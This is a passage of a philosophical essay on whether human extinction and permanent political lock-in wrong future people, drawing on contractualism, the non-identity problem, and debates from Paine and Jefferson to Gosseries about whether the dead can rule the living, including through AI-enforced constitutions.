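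Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, uses this theory to assess four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- it would end rational life and civilisation;
- it would cause existing people pain or death;
- it would cause psychological trauma.

She accepts only the pain or death and the trauma. The end of civilisation, apart from its effects on anyone, is an impersonal loss like the loss of the canyon. She argues that a principle can burden only people who exist when others follow it, so a principle that allows people not to create someone doesn't burden the person who is never born. Following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself.

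On this view, a disease that killed everyone would wrong its victims but no later generation, and the voluntary extinction that Parfit imagined would wrong nobody. Both claims hold however many generations would have followed.

### Could people who never exist have claims?

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that a contractualist doesn't have to ignore people who never exist. They consider, but do not adopt, the idea that non-existence is worth zero to a person and is therefore worse for her than a good life. If that were true, hardly anything would be permissible, because almost every principle affects who is born and so would give some people who are never born a strong objection to it.

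Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument draws on Parfit's last paper, in which he says that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. Parfit proposed a "wide" person-affecting principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. Beard and Kaczmarek infer that those who cause extinction fail to benefit the people who would otherwise have had good lives. If these people existed, they would have reason to be glad of their lives, and Beard and Kaczmarek think this reason counts against a principle that allows extinction.

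Suppose a couple would rather travel than have a child, although any child of theirs would be very happy. If people who never exist have strong claims, the couple wrong the child they don't have. Beard and Kaczmarek can avoid this conclusion because they allow that a claim to be brought into existence may weigh less than an existing person's claim to a better life. But if contractualists compare people's claims one at a time, each of the trillion people whom extinction would prevent from existing has only the same weak claim as the couple's child.

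A defender could reply that the choosers' reasons differ in strength. The couple have strong reasons to decide for themselves whether to become parents, while someone who would end humanity for a small benefit has only weak reasons to do so. This seems right, but it applies only when somebody imposes extinction on others. A last generation that chose to remain childless would consist of couples with the same strong reasons, so its choice would wrong nobody. Martin notes that Scanlon has come to doubt that contractualists should never add up different people's claims. If they may, a trillion weak claims could make the last generation's choice wrong, but people might then have a duty to have children whenever too few others did.

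Beard and Kaczmarek also point out that creating someone whose life is miserable seems to wrong that person, so someone can have a complaint about being created. This doesn't settle the matter, because the miserable person exists and can complain.

Officials deciding how much to spend on safer roads count the people they would save but not those people's descendants. Frick borrows this example from the philosopher John Broome, and it might seem to show that lives that never begin don't matter. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the officials also ignore any descendants who would be miserable, although most people who disregard happy possible lives still think miserable ones count. They suggest a better explanation, which is that officials know almost nothing about how the descendants' lives would go.

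They regard Finneron-Burns's position as one of several that a contractualist could take, and they do not claim that any of this would force her to change her mind. Their argument shows at most that claims to exist are compatible with contractualism.

Kaczmarek and Beard have also suggested that extinction could wrong people in the past. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, they defend an account on which a person who makes a great sacrifice to help others achieve a greater good has a complaint if those others fail to promote it. They call this the Unfinished Business Account. Knutzen's idea of the same name is about the value of the work itself, not a particular person's complaint. Finneron-Burns questions whether Kaczmarek and Beard's account creates a duty to prevent extinction.

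If the account is correct, extinction and lock-in can wrong the same person. A woman who died resisting a tyrant so that later generations could be free would have a complaint against anyone who ended humanity or made a new tyranny permanent. A doctor who died developing a vaccine would have a complaint about extinction, but not about a regime that kept vaccinating people. These complaints belong to people who have already died rather than to future people, so the account doesn't support the equivalence argument.

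### A subject who would not otherwise exist

Unlike extinction, lock-in seems to leave many future people with grounds for complaint, since every later generation lives under the regime. The non-identity problem casts doubt on this contrast.

Suppose the founders of a world government believe that changing anyone's genes is sinful. Their constitution permanently bans gene therapy, and AI systems enforce the ban. Two centuries later, Lena is born with a genetic fault that has no effect until she is 35, when it causes a painful illness that kills her at 40. Her doctors know how to cure it, but the AI systems would stop them. Her life is otherwise happy, and she is glad to have lived it.

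Like Pummer's carbon policy, the takeover changed who was born. Without it, doctors would have cured many people with Lena's illness, but Lena herself would never have existed. The founders therefore do not seem to have made her worse off.

This difficulty doesn't arise for people who were alive at the takeover, since the founders clearly could have made them worse off. But if eight billion people were alive then and a trillion came later, those eight billion would be less than 1% of everyone who ever lived under the regime. If they were the only people who could complain, the wrong of a takeover would be almost the same whether the regime lasted a century or a million years.

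Lena might have a complaint against someone other than the founders. Suppose a human council can repeal the ban when she is 35, but refuses. She exists whatever the council decides, and its refusal shortens her life by decades, so it makes her worse off in the ordinary sense. If no human can repeal the ban, any complaint about the lost cure must be against the founders.

Hanser's *Harming and Procreating* examines an account of harm that could help Lena. On this account, one person harms another by standing in an appropriate relation to some harm that the other suffers. It can explain how people who bury nuclear waste harm those whom the radiation later reaches, even if the decision to bury it affected who was born. Similarly, the founders could harm Lena by building the machines that later keep her doctors from treating her. Hanser asks whether the account also covers parents who conceive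 a disabled child when they could have conceived a different child without the disability. A regime that designed its subjects to be docile from birth would raise the same doubt, because there would be no later event to identify as the harm.

### Rights to a minimum standard

Another possibility is that everyone who ever lives has a right to a minimum standard of life. If the minimum includes treatment for curable fatal illnesses, the founders violated Lena's right, even though she would not otherwise have existed. The standard is what people owe her, so they can violate her right without making her life worse than another she could have had.

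Whether someone has a complaint of this kind then depends on how high the minimum is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* considers standards based on equality, on priority for the worse off, and on having enough. A comfortable regime might meet a standard based on having enough but fall far short of an egalitarian one. If Lena's neighbour is healthy and has everything the minimum requires, the neighbour has no such complaint, even though the constitution keeps everyone's lives much worse than they could be.

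Parfit raised a different objection, which Kumar discusses in *Risking Future Generations* (2018). Parfit imagined that his mother had conceived him knowing that he would have a short life, when she could have waited and had a healthier child instead. He wrote that he would not regret her choice, and that if it had given him a right nobody could fulfil, he would waive it. Lena might waive hers too, since she is glad to exist.

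But someone could have cured Lena after she was born, whereas nobody could give Parfit both his existence and a longer life. She can be glad that the takeover led to her birth and still insist on the treatment. Kumar adds that not regretting a decision is different from thinking it permissible. Whether Lena regrets the takeover depends on what it did for her, but whether it was permissible depends on how the founders treated the interests of future people when they chose without knowing anything about her.

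Extinction violates no later person's right to a minimum, because nobody is left to fall below it. It is also the only sure way to prevent such violations, since some people would probably fall below any reasonable minimum even in a free future. Someone who thought it always wrong to risk creating a person below the minimum would therefore have a reason to favour extinction. To avoid that result, the duty not to create such people has to allow some risk, as people accept some risk when they have children.

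### Wrongs to types of person

Kumar himself argues that the founders wrong Lena because of what they do to people in her position. He starts from ordinary cases of risk. A reckless driver who speeds past a child learning to ride a bicycle wrongs the child even if nothing happens. Similarly, if prospective parents ignore advice to take a drug for six months before conceiving, Kumar thinks they put their child at risk even if the child is born healthy and without the dangerous mutation. A claim about risk concerns a kind of person in a kind of situation, given what people know at the time, so we can make it without knowing who that person will be.

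Contractualists judge principles in the same general way, from the standpoints of the people a principle would affect. Kumar applies this to Parfit's example of a community that buries nuclear waste to raise its own standard of living, which risks giving people centuries later a disease that will kill them at about 40. People in the distant future, whoever they turn out to be, have strong reasons to reject a principle that allows this. Each person who then lives under the risk can say the community wronged her, because she occupies that standpoint. On this reasoning, the founders wronged Lena by imposing the ban on whoever would live under it.

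Finneron-Burns also argues, in her thesis *What we owe to future people*, that contractualism avoids the non-identity problem. She can therefore hold that people living under a regime have complaints against its founders, while people who never exist because of extinction have none. Scanlon has been more tentative. Martin quotes him as saying that he has no worked-out view, but that it isn't obvious to him that people in Lena's position have no objection.

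Martin thinks Kumar's view can mean either of two things, neither of which fits Scanlon's theory. It might mean that types of person have reasons of their own. But Scanlon asks what people owe to each other, and justifying a rule to an abstract description doesn't respect a person who doesn't share the reasons in that description. Or it might mean that Lena herself has a reason to object because the ban makes people of her type worse off. Martin replies that this isn't an objection on her own behalf if the founders didn't make *her* worse off.

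Martin uses the example of a health service to show how a broad type can mislead. The service must choose between an effective but expensive treatment for a painful disease and a cheaper, less effective one. Each treatment works only for patients with certain medical characteristics, so the choice determines who gets treated. "Future patients" as a type do better with the expensive treatment. But a patient whom only the cheaper treatment can help has a strong reason to want it, and it would be strange to reject it on her behalf.

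Lena's case differs from the patient's because the patient already has the disease and will suffer if the service chooses the expensive treatment. Before Lena was conceived, there was no one who would suffer if the founders failed. Her only reason to favour the takeover would be an interest in existing, and Martin agrees with Finneron-Burns that such an interest should not count. Martin's narrower point still holds, however, because Lena can lack a reason to support the takeover without being made worse off by it.

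Kumar could reply that the founders had to judge the ban by what they knew, and they could not know who would be born. Martin accepts this reasoning when a sick person already exists and nobody knows which treatment will suit her. In Lena's case, different people would be born under each constitution, so there is no one who might live under either and whose identity the founders simply don't know. Kumar's approach therefore requires that someone can object to how others treated her position even if she is no worse off herself. Many people already seem to believe this about the child on the bicycle, but the driver could have hurt that child, who would have existed anyway.

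Even if Kumar is right, extinction does not wrong the people it prevents from existing, because the standpoints he considers do not include an interest in existing. He also says that if people adopt a dangerous policy but the people it would endanger never exist, their choice was wrong but wronged no one. If a disease killed everyone a century after the takeover, before Lena was born, the founders would have acted just as badly, but she would have no complaint.

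### Harm without a comparison

The claim that the founders did not harm Lena assumes that harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner 2014) describes an alternative, non-comparative account, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be in a bad state. Lena's painful illness and early death are bad for her even though she would not otherwise have existed.

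In a 1999 paper, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold from a plane onto an island, making the islanders rich but breaking one man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks this doesn't justify breaking his arm. In her view, harming someone without his consent may be justified to save him from something worse, but not merely to give him an extra benefit. If existence is like the gold and the illness is like the broken arm, the founders harmed Lena and cannot defend themselves by pointing to the good parts of her life.

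The same reasoning applies, uncomfortably, to ordinary parents. Every child will suffer some pain and eventually die, and nobody consents to being born. Singh (*Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, 2012) argues that Shiffrin's account supports anti-natalism, the view that it is almost always wrong to have children, although Shiffrin seems unwilling to conclude this. If Singh is right, the founders have wronged Lena, but parents in a free society also wrong their children, and the only way to stop wronging future people is to stop creating them. A defender might reply that the founders could have allowed the cure, whereas parents cannot create a child who will never suffer. That difference would make the founders' conduct much worse, but it wouldn't show that parents do no harm.

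If harming someone means putting her in a bad state, rather than making her worse off than she would have been, a regime may also do no harm to subjects who are healthy and comfortable, unless being under permanent rule is itself bad for them. Extinction puts no later person in a bad state, so on this view it harms only people who exist when it happens.

### Duties that nobody in particular can claim

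Someone could hold that an act can be wrong even if nobody has a complaint against it. On the total view, the takeover is far worse than a free future even if it is worse for nobody. A duty to avoid such outcomes would make it wrong to cause the takeover, and also wrong to cause extinction when the future would have been good. Frick's view that humanity is valuable in itself could support a similar duty to preserve it.

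Kumar points out a problem with treating duties about the future as impersonal. People usually think that what they owe to particular others takes priority over other reasons, so workers who would lose their jobs because of climate policy could argue that their own claims come first. The founders' contemporaries might make the same argument if the takeover brought them peace. A duty based on the total view would also lead to the repugnant conclusion.

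Contractualism could be made impersonal. According to Martin, Katz proposes reading Scanlon's theory as an account of which acts are wrong, whether or not they wrong anyone. Martin objects that this would be a very different theory and could no longer support the claim that anyone wronged future people. It might show that the founders and the makers of a lethal disease both acted wrongly, but not that Lena, or the people the disease prevented from existing, had a complaint.

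### Do future people already have rights?

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that distant future people have rights now because they are "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He imagines that people today must either prevent climate change from harming those who will live in two thousand years or use the same resources for trivial benefits for themselves. If they choose the trivial benefits, Floris thinks they wrong those future people immediately, even if a later generation solves the problem and nobody suffers.

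Other philosophers say that future people will have rights only once they exist. Floris objects that this makes it unclear how anyone could wrong them now, before they have rights to violate. He compares future people with the dead. People can respect a dead woman's wishes because the wishes were hers, even though she no longer exists. In his view, people can also respect the value of someone who does not exist yet.

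If Floris is right, the founders wrong distant future people as soon as they try to make the ban permanent, even if the regime unexpectedly falls after fifty years. This is an advantage of his view in thinking about lock-in, since founders may act long before anyone knows whether a regime will last. Floris answers the non-identity problem much as Kumar does, by holding that the founders' wrong is to ignore the claims of expected persons, whoever they turn out to be. Martin's doubts about objections based on types therefore seem to apply to Floris's view as well.

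Floris doesn't think expected persons have the same moral status as people alive today. He argues that their status derives from the value of actual persons, just as the opportunity to educate poor children matters because of the education itself, and infers that an expected person has less value. When interests are equally weighty, present people's rights take priority, so a government should feed people who are starving now before preventing equally serious harm from climate change in two thousand years. But the serious interests of expected persons can still outweigh trivial interests of present ones.

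The founders could appeal to this if their takeover prevented a famine, because their contemporaries' need for food might matter as much as Lena's need for treatment. It is harder to accept that the living should take priority when the ban will go on killing people for a million years after the famine ends. Floris also leaves open the possibility that the status of expected persons depends on how likely they are to exist. People who might live a million years from now could then count for very little, even though a permanent constitution would govern them too.

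It is unclear whether extinction violates the rights of expected persons. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people will be alive in two thousand years unless somebody releases a disease that is certain to kill everyone. Before the release, those future people are expected persons. But given the release, they have no chance of existing, and Floris distinguishes expected persons from those who might exist but won't. His theory would need to specify which of these probabilities matters.

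Even if it is the earlier one, extinction would wrong these people only if it violated a right they hold. The rights Floris mentions, such as those to a sustainable environment and sufficient material resources, concern the conditions in which people live, and extinction leaves nobody in bad conditions. If people had a right to come into existence, extinction would violate it, but so might a couple who had planned a child and changed their minds.

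### Does ending correction explain either wrong?

Beard and Kaczmarek's account of claims to exist makes extinction and lock-in more alike than any of the other answers does. Suppose, as before, that an average life is worth 50 in a free future and 10 under the comfortable regime, and that different people live in each. If the founders take over, the people who would have lived in freedom lose lives worth 50, while the regime's subjects gain lives worth 10. If humanity dies out, the same free people lose the same lives, and nobody gains one. Extinction and the takeover could then wrong exactly the same people in the same way.

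However, these people are not the regime's subjects. Lena benefits from existing, so any complaint she has against the founders must rest on something other than a claim to exist. The table shows who has a complaint under each answer, excluding complaints about being ruled.

| Answer | Does the takeover wrong Lena? | Does it wrong her healthy, comfortable neighbour? | Does extinction wrong the people it prevents? |
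|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to a minimum standard | Yes, if the minimum includes the cure | Only if the minimum is very high | No |
| Wrongs to types of person | Yes | Perhaps, if people in that position could reasonably reject the constitution | No |
| Harm without comparison | Yes | Not unless the neighbour is in some bad state | No |
| Impersonal reasons | No, though the takeover may be wrong | No, though the takeover may be wrong | No, though causing extinction may be wrong |
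| Rights of expected persons | Yes | Perhaps, if the founders ignored the neighbour's claims | Only if there is a right to exist |
| Claims to exist | No, but it may wrong people who never exist | No, but it may wrong people who never exist | Yes |

One premise of the equivalence argument is that ending correction wrongs future people. In the case of extinction, this can be true only if people who never exist can have complaints. Beard and Kaczmarek allow for this, and Floris might if he added a right to exist, but Finneron-Burns and Kumar rule it out.

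Where extinction does wrong these people, it does so because they lose their lives, not because correction ends. They would lose their lives just as surely if the constitution they stood to inherit needed no correction. Correction matters much more directly for Lena, because repealing the ban would save her life.

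## Can one generation rule later ones, and would AI enforcement change that?

Lena's neighbour is healthy and comfortable but, like Lena, lives under a constitution that nobody alive can change, written by people who died long before either of them was born. They might both object to this alone, whatever the constitution contains. Only survivors can make this complaint, since extinction leaves nobody to rule. It doesn't obviously depend on the founders having made anyone worse off, so the non-identity problem may be a weaker objection to it than to Lena's complaint about the lost cure. But it does depend on the claim that dead people can rule the living, which philosophers dispute.

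### A quarrel about perpetual laws

After James II lost the English throne in 1688, Parliament promised that its members, their heirs and their "posterities" would submit to William and Mary for ever. A century later, the politician Edmund Burke argued that the nation had given up any right to choose its own governors by doing so. Thomas Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* (1791) that Parliament could bind the people who had delegated power to it, but that nobody could have delegated power over people who did not yet exist. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. English parents lost their authority over a child at twenty-one, so he saw no basis for a Parliament to keep authority over everyone's descendants for ever.

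Paine argued that a law stays in force after its makers die because living people could repeal it and don't, which "passes for consent". A clause that forbids repeal removes this justification, so Paine considered such clauses void. He also wrote that Parliament had neither the right nor the power to bind posterity. In 1791 he had little reason to separate the two claims, because dead legislators could not stop anyone from ignoring their clauses. Founders who left AI systems that kept enforcing their laws might have the power to bind later generations and still lack the right to do so.

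The *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* had already gone further. Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces. He argued that if a man could burden his land with debts that outlived him, he could spend the income of several generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of a nation.

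Jefferson used the naturalist Buffon's table of deaths to work out how long a nation could bind itself. A population with 23,994 births a year would contain 348,417 people over the age of twenty-one at any moment, and half of them would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since most of the adults who could have agreed to a law are dead by then, he concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

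Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law would leave later people just as free only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them. The founders' council of ten is an extreme case, because the people who want to repeal the constitution have no seat on it.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the principle did not altogether fit human affairs. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age. Each revision would create new factions and might leave the country temporarily without a government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, so would most property rights. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over the new rules.

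Madison also thought that people owe something to earlier generations for the improvements they inherit, and that a debt incurred to repel an invader may benefit people not yet born. He considered such burdens fair as long as they did not exceed what the dead had contributed. Founders whose takeover ended a century of war could appeal to this principle, though it would also limit what they could ask. Later generations might owe them taxes, or obedience for a time, but it is hard to see how any benefit could be large enough to require obedience for a million years.

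Madison also defended old constitutions by appealing to tacit assent. If people don't object to an established law, he argued, others may infer that they accept it. Without this assumption, even majority rule would not bind anyone born after a society adopted it. But silence is evidence of assent only where an objection might achieve something. If nobody can amend a constitution, people who have given up behave the same way as people who approve of it. Like Paine's defence of old laws, Madison's therefore covers old constitutions only if people could have changed them.

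### Can the dead rule at all?

Jefferson wrote that one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another. If a state announced that its laws applied to people living in other countries, those countries would dismiss the claim, and *Constitutions and Future Generations* raises the question of why a generation can't dismiss an inherited constitution in the same way. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman concludes that it can. In a passage quoted by Gosseries (2021) in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, he argues that a legal framework applies only as long as the government of the day affirms it, and that "only the future can enforce the law on the future." Future people are free to change inherited laws, and if they leave them alone, this is presumably because they want to.

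Gosseries defines ruling as prescribing rules and enforcing them. He compares making laws for later generations with applying a state's laws outside its territory. France can criminalize acts its citizens commit abroad because it can arrest them when they come home. A state can also seize a house that an offender abroad has left behind. Neither method works on people who will live after everyone now alive has died, because neither they nor today's police can travel through time.

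Gosseries imagines Armenia passing a law now that requires special commemorations of the genocide in 2115 and 2215. If Armenians abolish the duty in 2114, one could still say that the old law prescribes the ceremonies, but the people who passed it cannot make anyone hold them. He therefore distinguishes leaving rules to later people from ruling them.

He admits that inherited rules can be hard to escape, but he says this is because living people choose to uphold them. If a government wants to repudiate a debt taken on by a generation that has since died, a living creditor will insist on payment. If some citizens want to abandon an old constitution, others will defend it.

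Gosseries adds a qualification that is important for lock-in: lawmakers can sometimes remove in advance the means of breaking a law, which he calls "enforcement through deprivation". For example, a generation that prevented certain technologies from being developed would make it harder for later people to misuse them. He thinks this stretches the meaning of enforcement, since ordinary enforcement requires the enforcers to live at the same time as the people they police.

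Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, reports that Gosseries, once a fellow sceptic, has since argued that today's decisions do govern future people. Beckman replies that imposing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. He says governing requires de facto authority, roughly the ability to get people to comply in practice, and he thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have this over another.

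Whether the dead can rule the living is also a separate question from whether the living should feel bound by them. In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) argues that the will of the living should prevail over that of the dead, because people should have a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them, and decisions no longer affect the dead. The living may have good reasons, such as stability, to follow inherited amendment rules, and people today may have a duty to leave decent institutions behind. But Gosseries denies that later people would act illegitimately towards the dead by ignoring those rules. If he is right, machines that enforced a constitution for ever could make people obey it without giving it any authority over them.

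### Officials who carry out old instructions

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can rule the living. They first distinguish rule from influence. In the 1870s Christopher Latham Sholes introduced the QWERTY keyboard, which may be less efficient than the alternatives but is now too hard to replace. Sholes constrains which keyboard people use, but nobody is subject to his will, because he never commanded anyone to use it. By contrast, an employee named Kim is subject to the will of her bosses, who forbid her to use the bathroom outside scheduled breaks. They expect their order to guide her behaviour, and she complies, if only because disobeying would leave her much worse off.

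Patty works under the same rule at a large corporation. Senior managers made it, but her line manager enforces it. Patty is subject to the senior managers all the same, since the line manager accepts their instructions and carries them out. Magaña and González-Ricoy think that officials can connect the dead with the living in the same way. On their Mediated Subjection View, a past generation subjects a later one if three conditions hold:

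- the past generation tried to guide later people's behaviour through law;
- later officials treat the inherited law as giving them reasons and guiding their actions;
- those officials can make others comply, by force if need be.

Their main example is the US Constitution. Its authors meant to bind later generations, and Supreme Court justices often refer to their intentions and have the power to enforce what they wrote. Old patent laws that merely shaped later technologies are more like the QWERTY keyboard, which influences later generations without ruling them. Later generations' subjection is stronger where a constitution is rigid and precise and judges follow its authors' intentions, and weaker where people have amended it often or judges adapt it to new circumstances. A revolution that breaks the legal order ends the subjection.

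Magaña and González-Ricoy use this account to answer four objections. Beckman is right that the living can always stop complying, but every line manager could also refuse to cooperate, and senior managers still have authority as long as the line managers don't. Refusal is also difficult because people build their plans and their other laws around existing ones, and a coalition for change is hard to assemble. Inherited laws may therefore survive even when people would prefer different ones.

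Some writers reject the objection that the dead cannot enforce anything, arguing that enforcement involves more than making arrests. Somebody also has to decide what the police may do and which rules they apply, and people who have since died may have made those decisions. The executor of a will, for example, acts for someone who can no longer dismiss him.

Another objection draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that every legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the standard officials accept for deciding what counts as valid law. Each generation of officials has to accept its own standard, but that standard may require them to follow a constitution from 1787. The remaining objection is that unborn people cannot have legal obligations. Magaña and González-Ricoy agree, and say only that people become subject to old laws once they are born.

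These answers show that rule by the dead is at least coherent, but they make it rather easy to achieve. Hart allowed officials to accept the law for almost any motive, including habit and self-interest, and Magaña and González-Ricoy follow him. Suppose judges apply an old constitution only because today's voters like it and would remove judges who didn't. The voters then seem to be in charge, even though the dead wrote the rules. A harder test is whether the constitution would survive if most living people turned against it. Many old constitutions would eventually fail that test, but one enforced by machines might not.

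### If the officials are machines

Rule by the dead has always been vulnerable because it depends on the consent of living officials. Magaña and González-Ricoy concede that if all officials stopped accepting the inherited law, the living would no longer be subject to the dead. If AI systems built to follow the founders ran the courts, the police and the army, as in *AGI and Lock-in*, the regime would not need the consent of living officials, and they could not end it by withdrawing their consent. The idea that AI might remove this vulnerability is an inference from two separate literatures. The debate about rule by the dead has been about human judges and police officers, while writers on AI lock-in have mostly asked how long a regime could last.

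According to Magaña and González-Ricoy, Gosseries allowed that a past generation could in a sense enforce its laws by setting "intelligent time bombs", which would react to later events while remaining out of later people's reach. He dismissed the idea as too far-fetched. They reply that human officials already play this role. But officials can change their minds, so an AI system designed never to do so fits his description much better.

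Beckman's 2013 argument would fail in such a world, because it assumed that later people were free to change the law, so keeping it showed that they wanted it. His more recent claim that one generation is unlikely ever to have authority over another also looks less secure, although he could reply that forcing people to comply isn't the same as having authority over them.

A sceptic could still object that the machines, not the dead founders, enforce the constitution. The answer may depend on whether the machines are tools or agents. If they are tools, the founders are like someone who sets a trap and dies before it closes, and most people would say that this person injured the victim. If the machines are agents that understand the constitution and choose to follow it, they are intermediaries like Patty's line manager. The founders rule in both cases. They would stop ruling only if the machines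 came to act on values of their own, and the machines would then rule instead.

The Mediated Subjection View requires officials to treat the law as a source of reasons, and it is unclear whether a machine can do this. Hart's standard for human officials is low, since even one who follows the rules unthinkingly meets it. An AI judge that compared precedents, weighed arguments and explained its rulings would do much of what a human judge does. But someone who thinks that accepting a reason requires consciousness, or the ability to reject that reason, could deny that the AI accepts any reasons.

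A change to Patty's case suggests that this matters less than it seems. Suppose the senior managers replace her line manager with an electronic lock that opens the bathroom door only during scheduled breaks. The lock doesn't act for reasons, yet Patty hardly seems freer from the managers' will, since they still made the rule and nobody between them and her can now relent. A human intermediary has to accept the instructions because otherwise they would not reach Patty. If a device carries them out anyway, the requirement no longer seems to serve a purpose, and the view could drop it.

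The lock does differ from a supervisor, because Patty can disobey a supervisor and take the consequences but cannot disobey a lock. Similarly, the AI systems that enforce the founders' ban on gene therapy could punish doctors who treated Lena, which is rule in the ordinary sense, or destroy the equipment the doctors would need, which is closer to what Gosseries calls deprivation. Lena dies at 40 either way, and Gosseries himself asks why it should matter whether a rule or a mere state of affairs restricts people, if it restricts them equally.

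Machines could also subject later generations to the founders' rule more completely than a human court could. Magaña and González-Ricoy think that the dead rule less firmly than living superiors because the dead cannot threaten officials who deviate. A saved AGI that checked later systems would partly overcome this by giving the founders a means of enforcement, much as the power to dismiss a line manager does for senior managers. It would also interpret the constitution as the founders understood it, and Magaña and González-Ricoy expect subjection to be strongest under that kind of interpretation.

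AI enforcement of the founders' rules would not always count as law. Magaña and González-Ricoy hold that a legal system exists only where people generally comply with it, whether from conviction or from fear. If everyone resisted and the machines overpowered them, the founders would no longer have legal authority. They give the example of someone held in a basement at gunpoint, who is subject to another person's will but not to a law. People overpowered by machines would still have at least as strong a complaint against the founders as people who complied.

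### Rulers who do not die

Founders might stay in power themselves instead of leaving machines to rule for them. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite Caplan's worry that life extension could help dictators do this. The sceptics' arguments and Paine's claim that a man's authority ends when he dies don't apply to such rulers, because they are alive at the same time as their subjects and can give orders to the police.

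Jefferson's rule would give these subjects little help, because it protected newcomers only if their elders died within a normal lifespan. Suppose that nobody aged and accidents killed one adult in a thousand each year. Half of the adults alive when a law was made would still be alive 693 years later, so the law could last that long before it expired. If the population also grew by 1% a year, people who came of age after the law was made would be the majority after about 63 years, but would have to live under it for another 630.

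The subjects of immortal founders face ordinary tyranny that happens to last. They object to being ruled by somebody who doesn't answer to them, and would object just as much if the ruler were thirty years old. Magaña and González-Ricoy contrast a living dictatorship with an old constitution, which the living can always change, however difficult that is. Machine enforcement of the constitution removes much of this contrast. Some differences would remain, since an immortal ruler might relent when petitioned or grow crueller over the centuries, while the dead can do neither. A subject could reasonably prefer the fixed constitution because it is predictable, or the ruler because there is someone to persuade.

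### Domination and lost options

Republican political philosophers (no relation to the US party) hold that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Someone dominates you if they have unchecked power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start giving them at any time. This would explain why Lena's neighbour has a complaint despite being comfortable.

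Several philosophers, including Corey Katz, have discussed future people in terms of domination. In *Power and future people's freedom*, Beckman (2016) describes future people as dominated if they are vulnerable to an earlier generation's capacity to interfere with them. He argues that greenhouse gas emissions don't dominate anyone, because being hurt by climate change is different from being subject to somebody's power, but that constitutions can dominate later people under certain conditions. He concludes that a constitutional clause meant to protect future generations from climate change is more likely to contribute to their domination than to prevent it.

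This conflicts slightly with Beckman's denial that one generation can hold legal power over another. The conflict may arise partly because he regards constitutional provisions as instructions for later officials to carry out. Such instructions give an earlier generation a capacity to interfere, even if they take effect only when the officials cooperate. That capacity would be much greater if AI systems always carried out the instructions.

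Earlier generations always have some power over later ones, so a republican has to explain which kinds are objectionable. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025) ask in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?* whether people who never meet can relate to one another as equals. They think the question makes sense because an earlier generation's influence on a later one is continuous. They also think it is enough for earlier people to meaningfully include and protect later people's interests when making decisions. Founders who sincerely studied what future people would need, and then fixed the constitution for ever, might pass this test. A republican would probably object that good intentions don't limit the founders' power, just as a slave with a kind master is still under the master's power.

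Another difficulty is that dead founders cannot change their minds, whereas a slave has to watch his master's mood because the master could change his mind tomorrow. AI systems that follow the founders' instructions exactly have no discretion either, so nobody's whims threaten Lena's neighbour. It seems more accurate to say that the founders used their unchecked power once, on everybody who would ever live under them. Paine compared Parliament's clauses to the wills of dying kings, who left their people to a successor "like beasts of the field". People handed over in this way have a complaint even if the king can no longer alter his will.

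Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, defends a different account, in which a person's freedom consists of the options open to them. He assumes that people are free to do something only if they are able to do it, and that their overall freedom depends on how many options they have and how good those options are. People need options because their tastes change, because they learn by experiment and because they need choices to develop a sense of agency. Schmidt thinks these reasons apply at least as strongly to future people, since later generations may want to live very differently and can benefit from every earlier experiment.

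On this account it doesn't matter whether anyone rules. Lena lacks the option of a cure whether the founders banned it, destroyed the equipment or carelessly let the knowledge disappear. The account therefore covers the cases that Gosseries finds hard to separate. It also covers climate change, which Beckman leaves out.

Counting options has more trouble explaining what is wrong with a comfortable permanent regime. Suppose such a regime leaves each subject 1,000 valuable options, while a poorer democracy leaves each citizen 600. By this count, the regime's subjects are freer. They can't change their constitution, but for any one citizen among billions, that option is only a vote that will almost never decide anything. Schmidt's measure could give this option extra weight because of its quality, but it would still be one option among many. For a republican, losing it may leave the whole population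 unfree.

### What each account implies about extinction

The republican account gives future people no complaint against extinction, because extinction would leave no one to be dominated. Somebody with the power to end humanity would still dominate the people alive now, who would also have fewer secure options. Schmidt cites Maria Paola Ferretti's argument that a risk makes people less free by making it less likely that they can do what they choose. His example is a man whose partner has resolved to play Russian roulette with him while he sleeps. Neither the domination nor the loss of freedom gives a complaint to anyone whom extinction would prevent from existing.

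Schmidt's own answer depends on whether people should promote freedom or respect it. If they should promote it, they have reason to create more of it, especially for those who have little. If they should respect it, they must guarantee each person a sufficient amount and avoid reducing anyone's freedom without justification. Schmidt assumes that promoting freedom includes bringing free people into existence, but respecting it does not. If people should promote freedom, they therefore have a very strong reason to prevent extinction. Respect for freedom provides a weak reason, which applies only if people would have too little freedom for a period before extinction. A permanent totalitarian regime goes against both promoting and respecting freedom.

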